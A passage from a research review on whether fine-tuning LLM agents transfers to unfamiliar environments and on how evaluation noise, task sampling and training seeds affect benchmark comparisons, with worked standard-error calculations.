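Individual scores changed much more than these small averages, in both directions. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The released model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for key details, a skill that helps in both environments. But 12 of the 40 combinations of trained model and unfamiliar environment scored below the released model. Training the 3B model on BabyAI lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2% to 4.5%. The published scores are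 consistent with 200 ALFWorld test tasks. With that many tasks, the loss is about three standard errors even if we count the eight attempts at each task as one, so evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the 7B model trained on BabyAI fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step, so that a model trained there comes to rely on the list and chooses invalid actions where there is none. The loss is probably real, because it recurred in other training runs. A 7B model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but only 23.0% after further training on BabyAI. The explanation is less certain, because the 3B model trained on BabyAI was given the same list of actions and its WebShop score rose by 13 points.

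A gain in an unfamiliar environment can also come partly from familiarity with the harness. In all five environments, the model writes a thought and an action, then reads the result. Training on this pattern in one environment could reduce formatting errors in the others. This would appear as transfer between environments even if the model had learned nothing about planning or searching.

### Small gains on other people's tools

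Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report transfer between tool-use benchmarks in *SEAL*. They trained models by RL on BFCL V3, part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent works through several requests by calling functions. In ordinary RL, a failed attempt gets a reward of 0, whatever went wrong. SEAL adds a program that classifies failures by fixed rules, for example as a missing tool call or a wrong final state. During training, the program adds general hints to what the agent reads and gives more weight to attempts whose failures are easier to identify and repair. The agent does not get these hints during testing.

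One BFCL task shows a behaviour that might transfer to new tasks. A user asked for the price of a flight between two cities. The released model guessed the airport codes, received an error indicating that no route existed, and stopped. The trained model made the same guess and got the same error, but then looked up the codes and tried again.

On new BFCL V3 scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.00% as released, 30.75% with ordinary RL and 40.25% with SEAL. The 400 test examples are 100 scenarios in four versions each. Even if only the 100 scenarios count as independent, SEAL's gain over the released model is more than four standard errors.

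Hu and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on two parts of BFCL V4 and three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark in Rossi's case. The largest gain was in Retail, where the 7B model went from 16.67% to 26.32%. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the size of the Retail domain as 114 tasks, and Hu and colleagues' scores correspond exactly to 19 and 30 solved tasks. The unpaired standard error of the difference is

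$$\sqrt{\frac{0.167 \times 0.833}{114} + \frac{0.263 \times 0.737}{114}} = 0.054$$

or 5.4 points, which puts the gain of 9.65 points at about 1.8 standard errors. It is also the largest of ten gains, from two models on five sets of tasks. If training had no effect at all, the largest of ten independent differences would be about 1.5 standard errors on average, so this one is not remarkable.

The other gains on τ²-bench were smaller. In Airline, the 7B model solved 11 of the 50 tasks instead of 10. In Telecom, its score rose from 11.67% to 14.04%. However, 11.67% is not a whole number of tasks out of 114, while the other Telecom scores for the two Qwen2.5 models are. The baseline may come from a different set of tasks or from a calculation that the paper doesn't explain.

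The best evidence for transfer is that all ten scores rose. But they come from only two trained models, and Hu and colleagues made one training run for each condition, so a lucky run could have raised several scores. The comparison with ordinary RL is also uncertain. SEAL raised the 7B model's τ²-bench average 4.3 times as much as ordinary RL did, but ordinary RL raised it by only about one point, so the ratio means little. In Retail, the two trained models differed by eight tasks, or 1.3 standard errors.

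TRACE, Kang and colleagues' system, also starts from an agent's failures. A language model compares successful and failed runs to find skills the agent lacks, such as checking whether a booking qualifies for cancellation before cancelling it. Another language model writes practice environments for each skill, with the same tools as the target benchmark. RL then trains a separate small set of added weights for each skill, and a switching mechanism chooses among them for every token. On the Airline and Retail tasks together, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 32.9% to 48.2%.

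To test transfer, Kang and colleagues took an agent trained for τ²-bench and ran it on ToolSandBox, a benchmark of 129 scenarios with different tools. The released model completed 19 scenarios perfectly and the trained one completed 20. That gain of one scenario is 0.8 percentage points, below its standard error of about 4.5 points. An agent trained with TRACE on ToolSandBox itself completed 26 perfectly.

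The average partial score gives more reason to think that something transferred. ToolSandBox scores each run from 0 to 1 by the milestones it reaches, and the average rose from 0.411 to 0.482. When Kang and colleagues ran the released model three times with random sampling, the 95% confidence interval for this average was ±0.03. The gain is more than twice that, although the interval does not account for the choice of scenarios or for variation between training runs. The trained agent apparently got further through the unfamiliar tasks without finishing more of them, which is of little use to someone who needs finished tasks.

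### When the wording of a familiar task changes

In early work on agent fine-tuning, researchers tried to make models generalise by training them on varied data. AgentBank (2024), for example, collected more than 50,000 recorded agent runs. Other projects mixed ordinary conversations into the agent data, on the theory that training on agent data alone damages a model's general abilities.

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) examined whether two such methods, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, had taught models to do the tasks or only to reproduce recorded actions. Both methods' training data included ALFWorld, the household environment. The researchers wrote five variations of the description of the available actions, changing the words or their order but not the meaning, and tested Llama 3 8B models on each.

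| Model | Original wording | Average of the five changed versions | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| AgentGym | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 49.3% | 44.8% |

Across the changed versions, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym lost about half their success rate on average, and in one version almost all of it. These drops are too large to be evaluation noise. The scores are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, which gives a single score a standard error of about 4 points, and the other two models varied by about as much as that predicts. Agent-FLAN's lead over the Instruct model, the version Meta trained to follow instructions, fell from 45 points with the original wording to an average of about 10 across the changed versions. Most, though perhaps not all, of its lead therefore depended on the exact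 wording.

Fu and colleagues' own method, AgentRefine, trains on runs that contain mistakes and corrections. GPT-4o invents an environment with places, objects and allowed actions, then plays both the game master and the player. The small model is trained to produce only the correct steps, including those that follow a mistake. The idea is that a model which has practised recovering from errors can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

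AgentRefine's steady scores are weaker evidence for this idea than they look. Its training data did not include ALFWorld, so the model had no ALFWorld wording to memorise. The released Instruct model's scores were equally steady without AgentRefine's training. A fairer test would train one model on ALFWorld runs with corrections and another on runs without them, then change the wording for both.

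AgentRefine's score of 44.8% on ALFWorld is the more impressive result. It is twice the Instruct model's score, a difference of about four standard errors, and ALFWorld was absent from AgentRefine's fine-tuning data. The synthetic environments in that data do have a similar form to ALFWorld, with places to visit, objects to handle and a fixed list of actions. Fu and colleagues compared the instructions of the two and found them only moderately similar.

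Some of the evidence for learning from corrections comes from very few tasks. When the researchers removed the correction steps from what the model learned, success on SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, fell from 7.7% to 4.4%, which they describe as a drop of about 43%. These scores are consistent with a test of 90 tasks, which would mean the model solved four instead of seven. The share of intermediate steps completed also fell, from 33.1% to 22.7%. This is better evidence because it draws on more than a handful of successes.

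### SFT or RL for unfamiliar environments

The common view that SFT makes a model memorise while RL makes it generalise comes from 2025 work by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). The paper lists several reasons why comparisons of SFT and RL can mislead. Some studies stopped SFT early, some used data of uneven quality, and many used small or older models. Many also measured whether fine-tuning damaged existing abilities, which is different from whether it produced new ones.

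RL also often uses much more data than SFT, because it generates many attempts during training while SFT learns from a set of recorded solutions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models as many correct solutions by SFT as RL would have used, which greatly improved generalisation. When they matched the total number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL, and with a better mix of sources it did better. They found that larger datasets contain more of the rare methods of solving a problem, and that these methods carry over to new problems. The experiments concern reasoning, however. More solutions may not help as much with interpreting unknown tools and reacting to errors, which an agent must also do in an unfamiliar environment.

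There is little direct evidence for agents. Kang and colleagues compared two general-purpose training methods on the 164 Airline and Retail tasks of τ²-bench, starting from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model and with matched training budgets. The released model solved 54 tasks. It solved 53 after SFT on a broad collection of public agent runs, and 63 after RL in synthetic environments unrelated to the benchmark. This looks like the familiar pattern of RL generalising better than SFT, but the difference between the two methods is only 1.2 standard errors, and they also used different training data.

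A cleaner comparison in the same paper used the practice environments written for τ²-bench. One model learned by SFT from successful runs in those environments, and another learned by RL in the same environments. They solved 62 and 67 of the 164 tasks, a difference of about 0.6 standard errors. Because the practice environments imitate the benchmark's tools, this comparison tests generalisation to new tasks with familiar tools, not to unfamiliar environments.

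As with Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified, RL did much worse without SFT first. When Vattikonda and colleagues skipped SFT and applied RL directly, Llama's score on WorkArena's held-out tasks rose from 4.2% to 11.5%, while Qwen's fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. SFT alone raised Llama to 26.4% and Qwen to 21.0%. The models seldom earned a reward when trained with RL directly, so any advantage RL has in generalising was unlikely to show in these runs.

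Both SFT and RL can make a model worse in unfamiliar environments. The losses that Xi and colleagues found all followed RL. But Agent-FLAN, which was trained with SFT, scored 25.0% on BabyAI, a benchmark not in its training data, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.5%. If BabyAI has 112 test tasks, as seems likely from the scores, the deficit is more than three standard errors. Even AgentRefine scored 8 points below the Instruct model on BabyAI, but that difference is only 1.2 standard errors.

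Part of the deficit may come from the choice of starting model rather than from the agent data. Fu and colleagues mostly fine-tuned Llama 3 base models, which lacked the extensive instruction training and RL that Meta gave the Instruct version. A low score could therefore mean that fine-tuning damaged an ability or that the model never had it. Xi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning Qwen's instruction-trained models and using those same models as the baseline.

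## Evaluation noise from repeated runs and small task sets

Released and fine-tuned models often differ by only a few solved tasks, on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. Such a difference can arise by chance because an agent may fail a task it solved on another attempt, and because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks.

A reader can therefore ask whether the model would score the same again on these tasks, and whether it would score the same on other tasks of the kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two quantities involved. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is the success rate on the wider set of similar questions.

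Sometimes only the first question matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. But a claim that fine-tuning produced a better agent also covers tasks outside the benchmark, so it needs an answer to the second question.

### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary on a fixed set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, SWE-bench Verified. It tested Qwen3-32B, a version of that model fine-tuned for coding (DeepSWE-Preview), and the much larger Devstral 2, which has 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two harnesses. The researchers wrote one, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained in it. DeepSWE-Preview was trained in the other, R2E-Gym.

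Each model ran in each harness at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, giving 12 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 task attempts. The table shows the average score in percent ± the standard deviation of single-run scores.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
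| DeepSWE-Preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 points in the least variable configuration and by 6.0 points in the most variable one. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Ranges grow with the number of runs (ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average), so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other studies.

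Suppose someone ran that configuration twice and presented the second run as a fine-tuned model. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.4$, or 2.0 points, so the "fine-tuned" model would lead by 2 points or more about one time in six. Run-to-run variation can't produce gains as large as DeepSWE-Preview's over Qwen3-32B, which were 10.5 points in R2E-Gym and 15 points in nano-agent at the recommended temperatures.

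Other benchmarks can be noisier. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, reports three rounds for each of eight agents, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but its lead over the next agent was large enough that it came first in every round.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

In all six pairs in the table, the standard deviation at temperature 0 is at least as large as at the recommended temperature, even though the model always continues with its most probable token at temperature 0, which should make two runs of the same task identical. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that temperature 0 reduces the variation between runs.

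Rounding causes these differences between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many requests together, and the order of the additions depends on the number of requests, how the server splits up the work and which hardware it uses. The probabilities of the next token therefore differ very slightly from run to run. This changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied, but a run contains thousands of tokens, and one different choice is enough to make two runs diverge. Tools can add further variation, for instance through timing.

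Bjarnason and colleagues show what one such choice did in a task from Django, a Python framework for websites. The task was to make Paginator, the class that splits results into pages, work with Python's standard loops. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

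In the first run, the model guessed a file name and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the model searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so a small difference in wording can lead to a different search, result and repair.

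Two runs still diverge at temperature 0, only later. For DeepSWE-Preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first few percent of a run.

Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under test. DeepSWE-Preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, it scored 3.1 points below Qwen3-32B, the model it was fine-tuned from. That deficit is about four standard errors for averages of ten runs, so a few bad runs don't explain it. A researcher who chose temperature 0 to get a cleaner comparison would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model worse in its own training harness.

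### What pass@k and pass^k add

Repeated attempts also show how an agent's successes are spread over the tasks. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed, each averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{at least one success: } 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \qquad\quad \text{all successes: } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

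Each bracket counts the ways to pick $k$ attempts, so the second estimate is the share of all $k$-attempt selections that contain only successes.

DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it solved the same 34.4% of tasks every time and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. Its actual results lie between these cases, so it solves some tasks reliably, fails many consistently, and varies from run to run on the rest.

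Pass^5 and pass@5 can separate two effects of fine-tuning that look the same in pass@1. A model may become more consistent on tasks it already solved occasionally, which raises pass^5 much more than pass@5. It may also solve tasks it never solved before, which raises pass@5 as well. Greater consistency is valuable to a company whose agent gets one attempt per customer, but it is not a new ability. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is never fair, because extra attempts alone can raise the score. Devstral 2 scored 24.9 points higher in R2E-Gym with five attempts than with one, at temperature 0 and with no change to the model.

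### Variation within tasks and between tasks

The standard error of a success rate has two parts, one from variation between runs on the same tasks and one from the choice of tasks. Rerunning the same 500 tasks does not measure how much the score would change with a different 500.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model solves task $i$, and $p$ the average of these probabilities over all tasks of the kind. A single attempt at task $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The average of this over tasks is the within-task variance:

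$$\sigma_w^2 = \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = p - \mathrm{E}[p_i^2]$$

The between-task variance measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model:

$$\sigma_b^2 = \mathrm{E}[p_i^2] - p^2$$

When the two are added, $\mathrm{E}[p_i^2]$ cancels and leaves $p(1-p)$, the variance in the usual formula for a single run. With $K$ runs over $N$ tasks, Miller shows that only the within-task part shrinks:

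$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{N}$$

For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, $p$ is 0.239, so a single run on 500 freshly drawn tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.239 \times 0.761/500}$, or 1.9 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points. The corresponding variances are 3.6 and 2.0, so variation between runs accounts for a little over half of the total variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks and corresponds to a standard error of 1.3 points. Averaging ten runs on the same tasks reduces the total standard error from 1.9 to about 1.4 points, but more runs cannot reduce it below 1.3.

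The same calculation for all 12 configurations gives within-task shares of the variance from 18% to 93%, with a median of 51%. Most of that spread could be chance, because a variance estimated from ten runs is only accurate to within about half its value. The median agrees with a pattern Wang found on many benchmarks. Exactly half of the variance lies within tasks when task difficulty for a model follows a particular beta distribution, with most tasks very easy or very hard and relatively few in between.

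Wang also describes a more precise way to estimate run-to-run variation, which is to compute the variance of the attempts at each task and average it over the tasks, instead of comparing the total scores of a few runs. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the task-level one. This is another reason to publish the result of every attempt and not only the totals.

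The noise may come from only some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, eight times on 128 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 83 in no run and 10 in every run, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. The model may still be able to solve some of the 83, since a task with a 10% chance of success per run has a 43% chance of going unsolved in all eight.

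The split also explains why Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the within-task variance is 1/6 and the between-task variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 (ignoring rounding), the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-task variance falls to 0, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4, the same as the previous total. A single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and averaging several runs no longer reduces that uncertainty. Wang similarly found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, within-task variance dominated at temperature 0.8 and between-task variance at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

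The standard error that includes variation both between tasks and between repeated runs is better seen as a minimum, because benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed a screening by people, and "another 500 of the same kind" has no exact meaning. Miller calls the population of tasks hypothetical and unseen. The tasks in a particular workplace may be systematically different, and the standard error does not account for that difference. The smaller error from repeated runs alone would be right only if the benchmark's tasks were the only ones of interest.

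### The intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that lies between tasks is called the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

An ICC of 1 means each task always turns out the same way, so a second run adds no information, while an ICC of 0 means the model has the same chance of success on every task. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym has an ICC of about 0.46.

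*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC with 64 attempts per question. It used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The models in the table could search the web. The within-task variances are calculated from the published ICC and between-task variances.

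| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Between tasks | Within tasks | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

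Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but their figures don't support this rule. On GAIA Level 3, they interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency, though its within-task variance is more than twice that of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is consistent there because it nearly always fails, and its ICC is low because its success rate varies so little between tasks. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is 14 points more accurate and has a lower ICC. The lower ICC is no reason to doubt the gain, since a model that improved until it had a 95% chance of success on every task would have an ICC of 0.

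The intraclass correlation (ICC) helps researchers decide whether to add tasks or repeat them. If a researcher can run 500 attempts and the ICC is 0.5, running 100 tasks five times each gives a standard error 1.7 times as large as running 500 tasks once. Adding tasks averages out variance both between tasks and between attempts at the same task, while repeating attempts averages out only the latter. Repeating attempts becomes the better use of money once the benchmark has no more tasks.

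The study's method overestimates the intraclass correlation (ICC) from only a few attempts per question. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, the estimate was 0.65 with two attempts per question and 0.56 with 64. An average of two attempts is noisy, and that noise makes the questions look more different from one another than they are.

### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Five attempts at each of 100 tasks produce 500 results, but those results carry less information than 500 different tasks would. If an analyst treats them as independent, the calculated variance is $p(1-p)/(NK)$. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives

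$$1 + (K-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}$$

With five attempts per question and an ICC of 0.65, the correct variance is 3.6 times the one calculated by treating attempts as independent, so the correct standard error is 1.9 times as large. The understatement grows with more attempts per question. If GPT-5's 3,200 attempts on the 50 FRAMES questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be ±1.5 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report ±8.5 points, which is consistent with using one average per question.

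The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranks agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts at each. Wang criticises the benchmark's published confidence intervals because they reflect only the variation between runs. A 2026 reanalysis of 52,104 public attempts by 26 agents used a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at a task together. It could not distinguish 24 of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%. Treating the attempts as independent made the intervals only about half as wide as they should have been.

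The agents were fairly consistent, with ICCs between 0.5 and 0.8, so further attempts at the same 89 tasks would have helped little. The benchmark has too few tasks to separate agents that close together. It does separate agents that are far apart, and 77% of all 325 pairs were distinguishable. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems, found something similar. With five runs per agent and a task-by-task comparison, 45 of its 55 pairs were distinguishable. Small benchmarks can show that one agent is much better than another, but a released model and its fine-tuned version are often closer together, like neighbours in a ranking.

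### Twenty tasks

Song and colleagues' study of the String interface is an extreme case, with only 20 test tasks. Each task is worth 5 points, so a single run cannot show a gain smaller than that.

| Model | Solved before fine-tuning | Solved after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 | 18 | 10 |

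The largest gain, 15 points for Gemma 4-E4B, has an unpaired standard error of 14 points. In the most favourable case, the fine-tuned model solved three new tasks and failed none that the base model had solved. Even then, if training had made no difference and each changed result was equally likely to go either way, all three changes would favour the fine-tuned model one time in eight. With 20 tasks, the fine-tuned model would need six new successes and no losses, a gain of 30 points, for the probability of such a one-sided result in either direction to fall below 5%.

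Three of the four models improved and none got worse, which is somewhat better evidence than any one model's result. But all four were trained on the same records and tested on the same 20 tasks, so a few tasks that happened to suit the training data could have helped them all. Song and colleagues call the study an initial proof of concept. The drop in generated tokens is less affected by this problem, because it was between 52% and 79% for all four models, and an effect that large can show up clearly on 20 tasks.

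In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes being misled by an even smaller set, a family of five tasks. One agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the lead came from a single task with a difference of 0.300. When Jarmak then ran both configurations three times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task vanished.

### Comparing two models task by task

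Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and so cancels out the variation in difficulty that both models share.

Take the released model that solved 24 of 100 tasks and the fine-tuned version that solved 27. The unpaired standard error was about 6 points. Suppose the task-by-task results look like this:

| | Fine-tuned model solves the task | Fine-tuned model fails |
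|---|---|---|
| Released model solves the task | 20 | 4 |
| Released model fails | 7 | 69 |

The models agree on 89 tasks, which reveal nothing about which model is better. The fine-tuned model won seven tasks and lost four. With $w$ tasks won and $l$ lost out of $N$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{w + l - \frac{(w-l)^2}{N}}$$

which is 3.3 points here, a little over half of the unpaired figure. The 3-point gain is still less than one standard error. If each of the 11 changed tasks was equally likely to go either way, the fine-tuned model would win at least seven of them 27% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, also relies only on the tasks won and lost.

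The same 3-point gain could have come from 18 tasks won and 15 lost, and the standard error would then be 5.7 points, barely smaller than the unpaired one. The totals would still be 24 and 27, so a reader needs the numbers of tasks won and lost to tell the two cases apart. A paper can report these in one line. Where they are missing, a reader can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on a very large number of model pairs, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In this example, that is about 4.3 points.

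Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. In a single score, about half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, which repetition cannot reduce. In a paired difference, most of that variance cancels, especially if the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint, as a fine-tuned model and its baseline do. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from variation in the models' answers. One run led the other by 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints.

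It is therefore worth running both models several times on the full benchmark. However, fine-tuning that helps on some kinds of task and hurts on others will leave more variation between tasks, and the task-by-task differences should be checked for this. Bjarnason and colleagues' table of how many runs a comparison needs does not include variation between tasks. It also treats the two models as fixed, so it does not cover variation between models trained by the same recipe.

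### When tasks come in groups

Even a paired comparison assumes that the tasks are independent of one another. Often they come in groups, such as bugs from the same codebase or requests to the same shop, and a model that handles one well is likely to handle the others well. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $d_i$ is the difference between the models on task $i$ and $\bar{d}$ the average difference, the clustered standard error is

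$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups } c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

When deviations within a group go in the same direction, they add up and increase the standard error. If every task is its own group, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired one. For single scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found clustered standard errors three times as large as the ordinary ones.

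Nguyen compared two agents built on the same Gemma model, one of which had an additional sub-agent step. Each agent attempted the same 128 tasks, drawn from 19 codebases, four times. The modified agent succeeded in 118 of its 512 attempts and the original in 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points.

The gain is 2.9 standard deviations when only run-to-run variation is considered, so the modified agent is very probably better on these 128 tasks. Part of the gain may still be due to the original agent scoring low by chance, since it had succeeded in 103 attempts in an earlier session on the same tasks. The modified agent did better on 24 tasks, worse on 11 and equally well on 93. If each of the 35 tasks that differed were equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least this favourable to the modified agent would occur about 2% of the time.

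With codebases as the units, the probability rises to 4%. This is above the 2.5% limit Nguyen had set before the experiment, so Nguyen recorded the gain as not confirmed. The net gain across all 19 codebases was equivalent to solving 5.25 more tasks, and 4.25 of that came from the three codebases with the largest gains, which contain 27 of the 128 tasks. The modified agent may be better at fixing bugs in general or only in a few codebases, and more runs on the same tasks could not show which.

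## Training noise and the choice of the best run

The standard errors so far leave out the variation between training runs. Only the fine-tuned model has this variation, because the same training recipe could have produced many different models, while everyone who downloads the released model gets the same weights.

### Checkpoint claims and recipe claims

A reported gain can support two claims. The checkpoint claim is that one set of fine-tuned weights solves more tasks than the released model. The recipe claim is that the training method tends to produce a better model. A company that wants to download the fine-tuned model needs only the checkpoint claim. A research group that recommends a dataset or a reward needs the recipe claim, because anyone who follows its advice will end up with different weights.

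Suppose the models a recipe can produce have an average pass@1 of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ around it (the training noise), and testing one of them adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ (the evaluation noise). The score of a single fine-tuned model then typically misses $\mu$ by

$$\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

More evaluation runs and more tasks reduce $\sigma_E$ but not $\sigma_T$. Ten evaluations of one checkpoint can therefore support a claim about that checkpoint, but we can't estimate $\sigma_T$ from them.

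*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by RL with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how far a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant when tested on its own. A researcher who had only the second model could have made a sound claim about that checkpoint but drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward. The averages for the two rewards differed by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs alone spanned 0.18.

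### What a training seed changes

In SFT the recorded runs are fixed, and the seed sets the order in which the model is trained on them. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a different order leads to a different final model. Many developers also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the released weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The seed also determines the random numbers that part of the adapter starts from.

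Changing the SFT seed usually leaves the training data unchanged, but that data is also partly random because the stronger model sampled the runs that the small model imitates. Repeating both data collection and training could therefore produce more variation than repeating training alone.

In RL, the seed affects the training data because it determines the order of the tasks and the random sampling of the attempts the model learns from. If a model happens to solve a hard task early on, training makes similar solutions more likely in later attempts. In another run, the model may fail the same task every time and get no signal from it. The rounding differences that make two evaluation runs diverge can also affect RL, so two runs with the same seed may produce different models.

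### How far apart the seeds land

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models by SFT to reason in Greek. They first compared datasets and training schedules using one run of each, then trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured up to then, and they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

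The questions were the same each time, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so nearly all of this variation came from training. The weakest model left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, against 10% and 3% for the other two, so some of its lower score came from formatting rather than reasoning. The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points, but an estimate from so few runs is very imprecise, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

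Three other studies, each using three seeds, found smaller spreads. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated the RL training of models that write code. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents such as Claude Code were asked to improve a 4B model in five subjects. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find and fix problems in machine-learning projects, starting every RL run from the same SFT checkpoint.

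| Study | Model size | What the score measures | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
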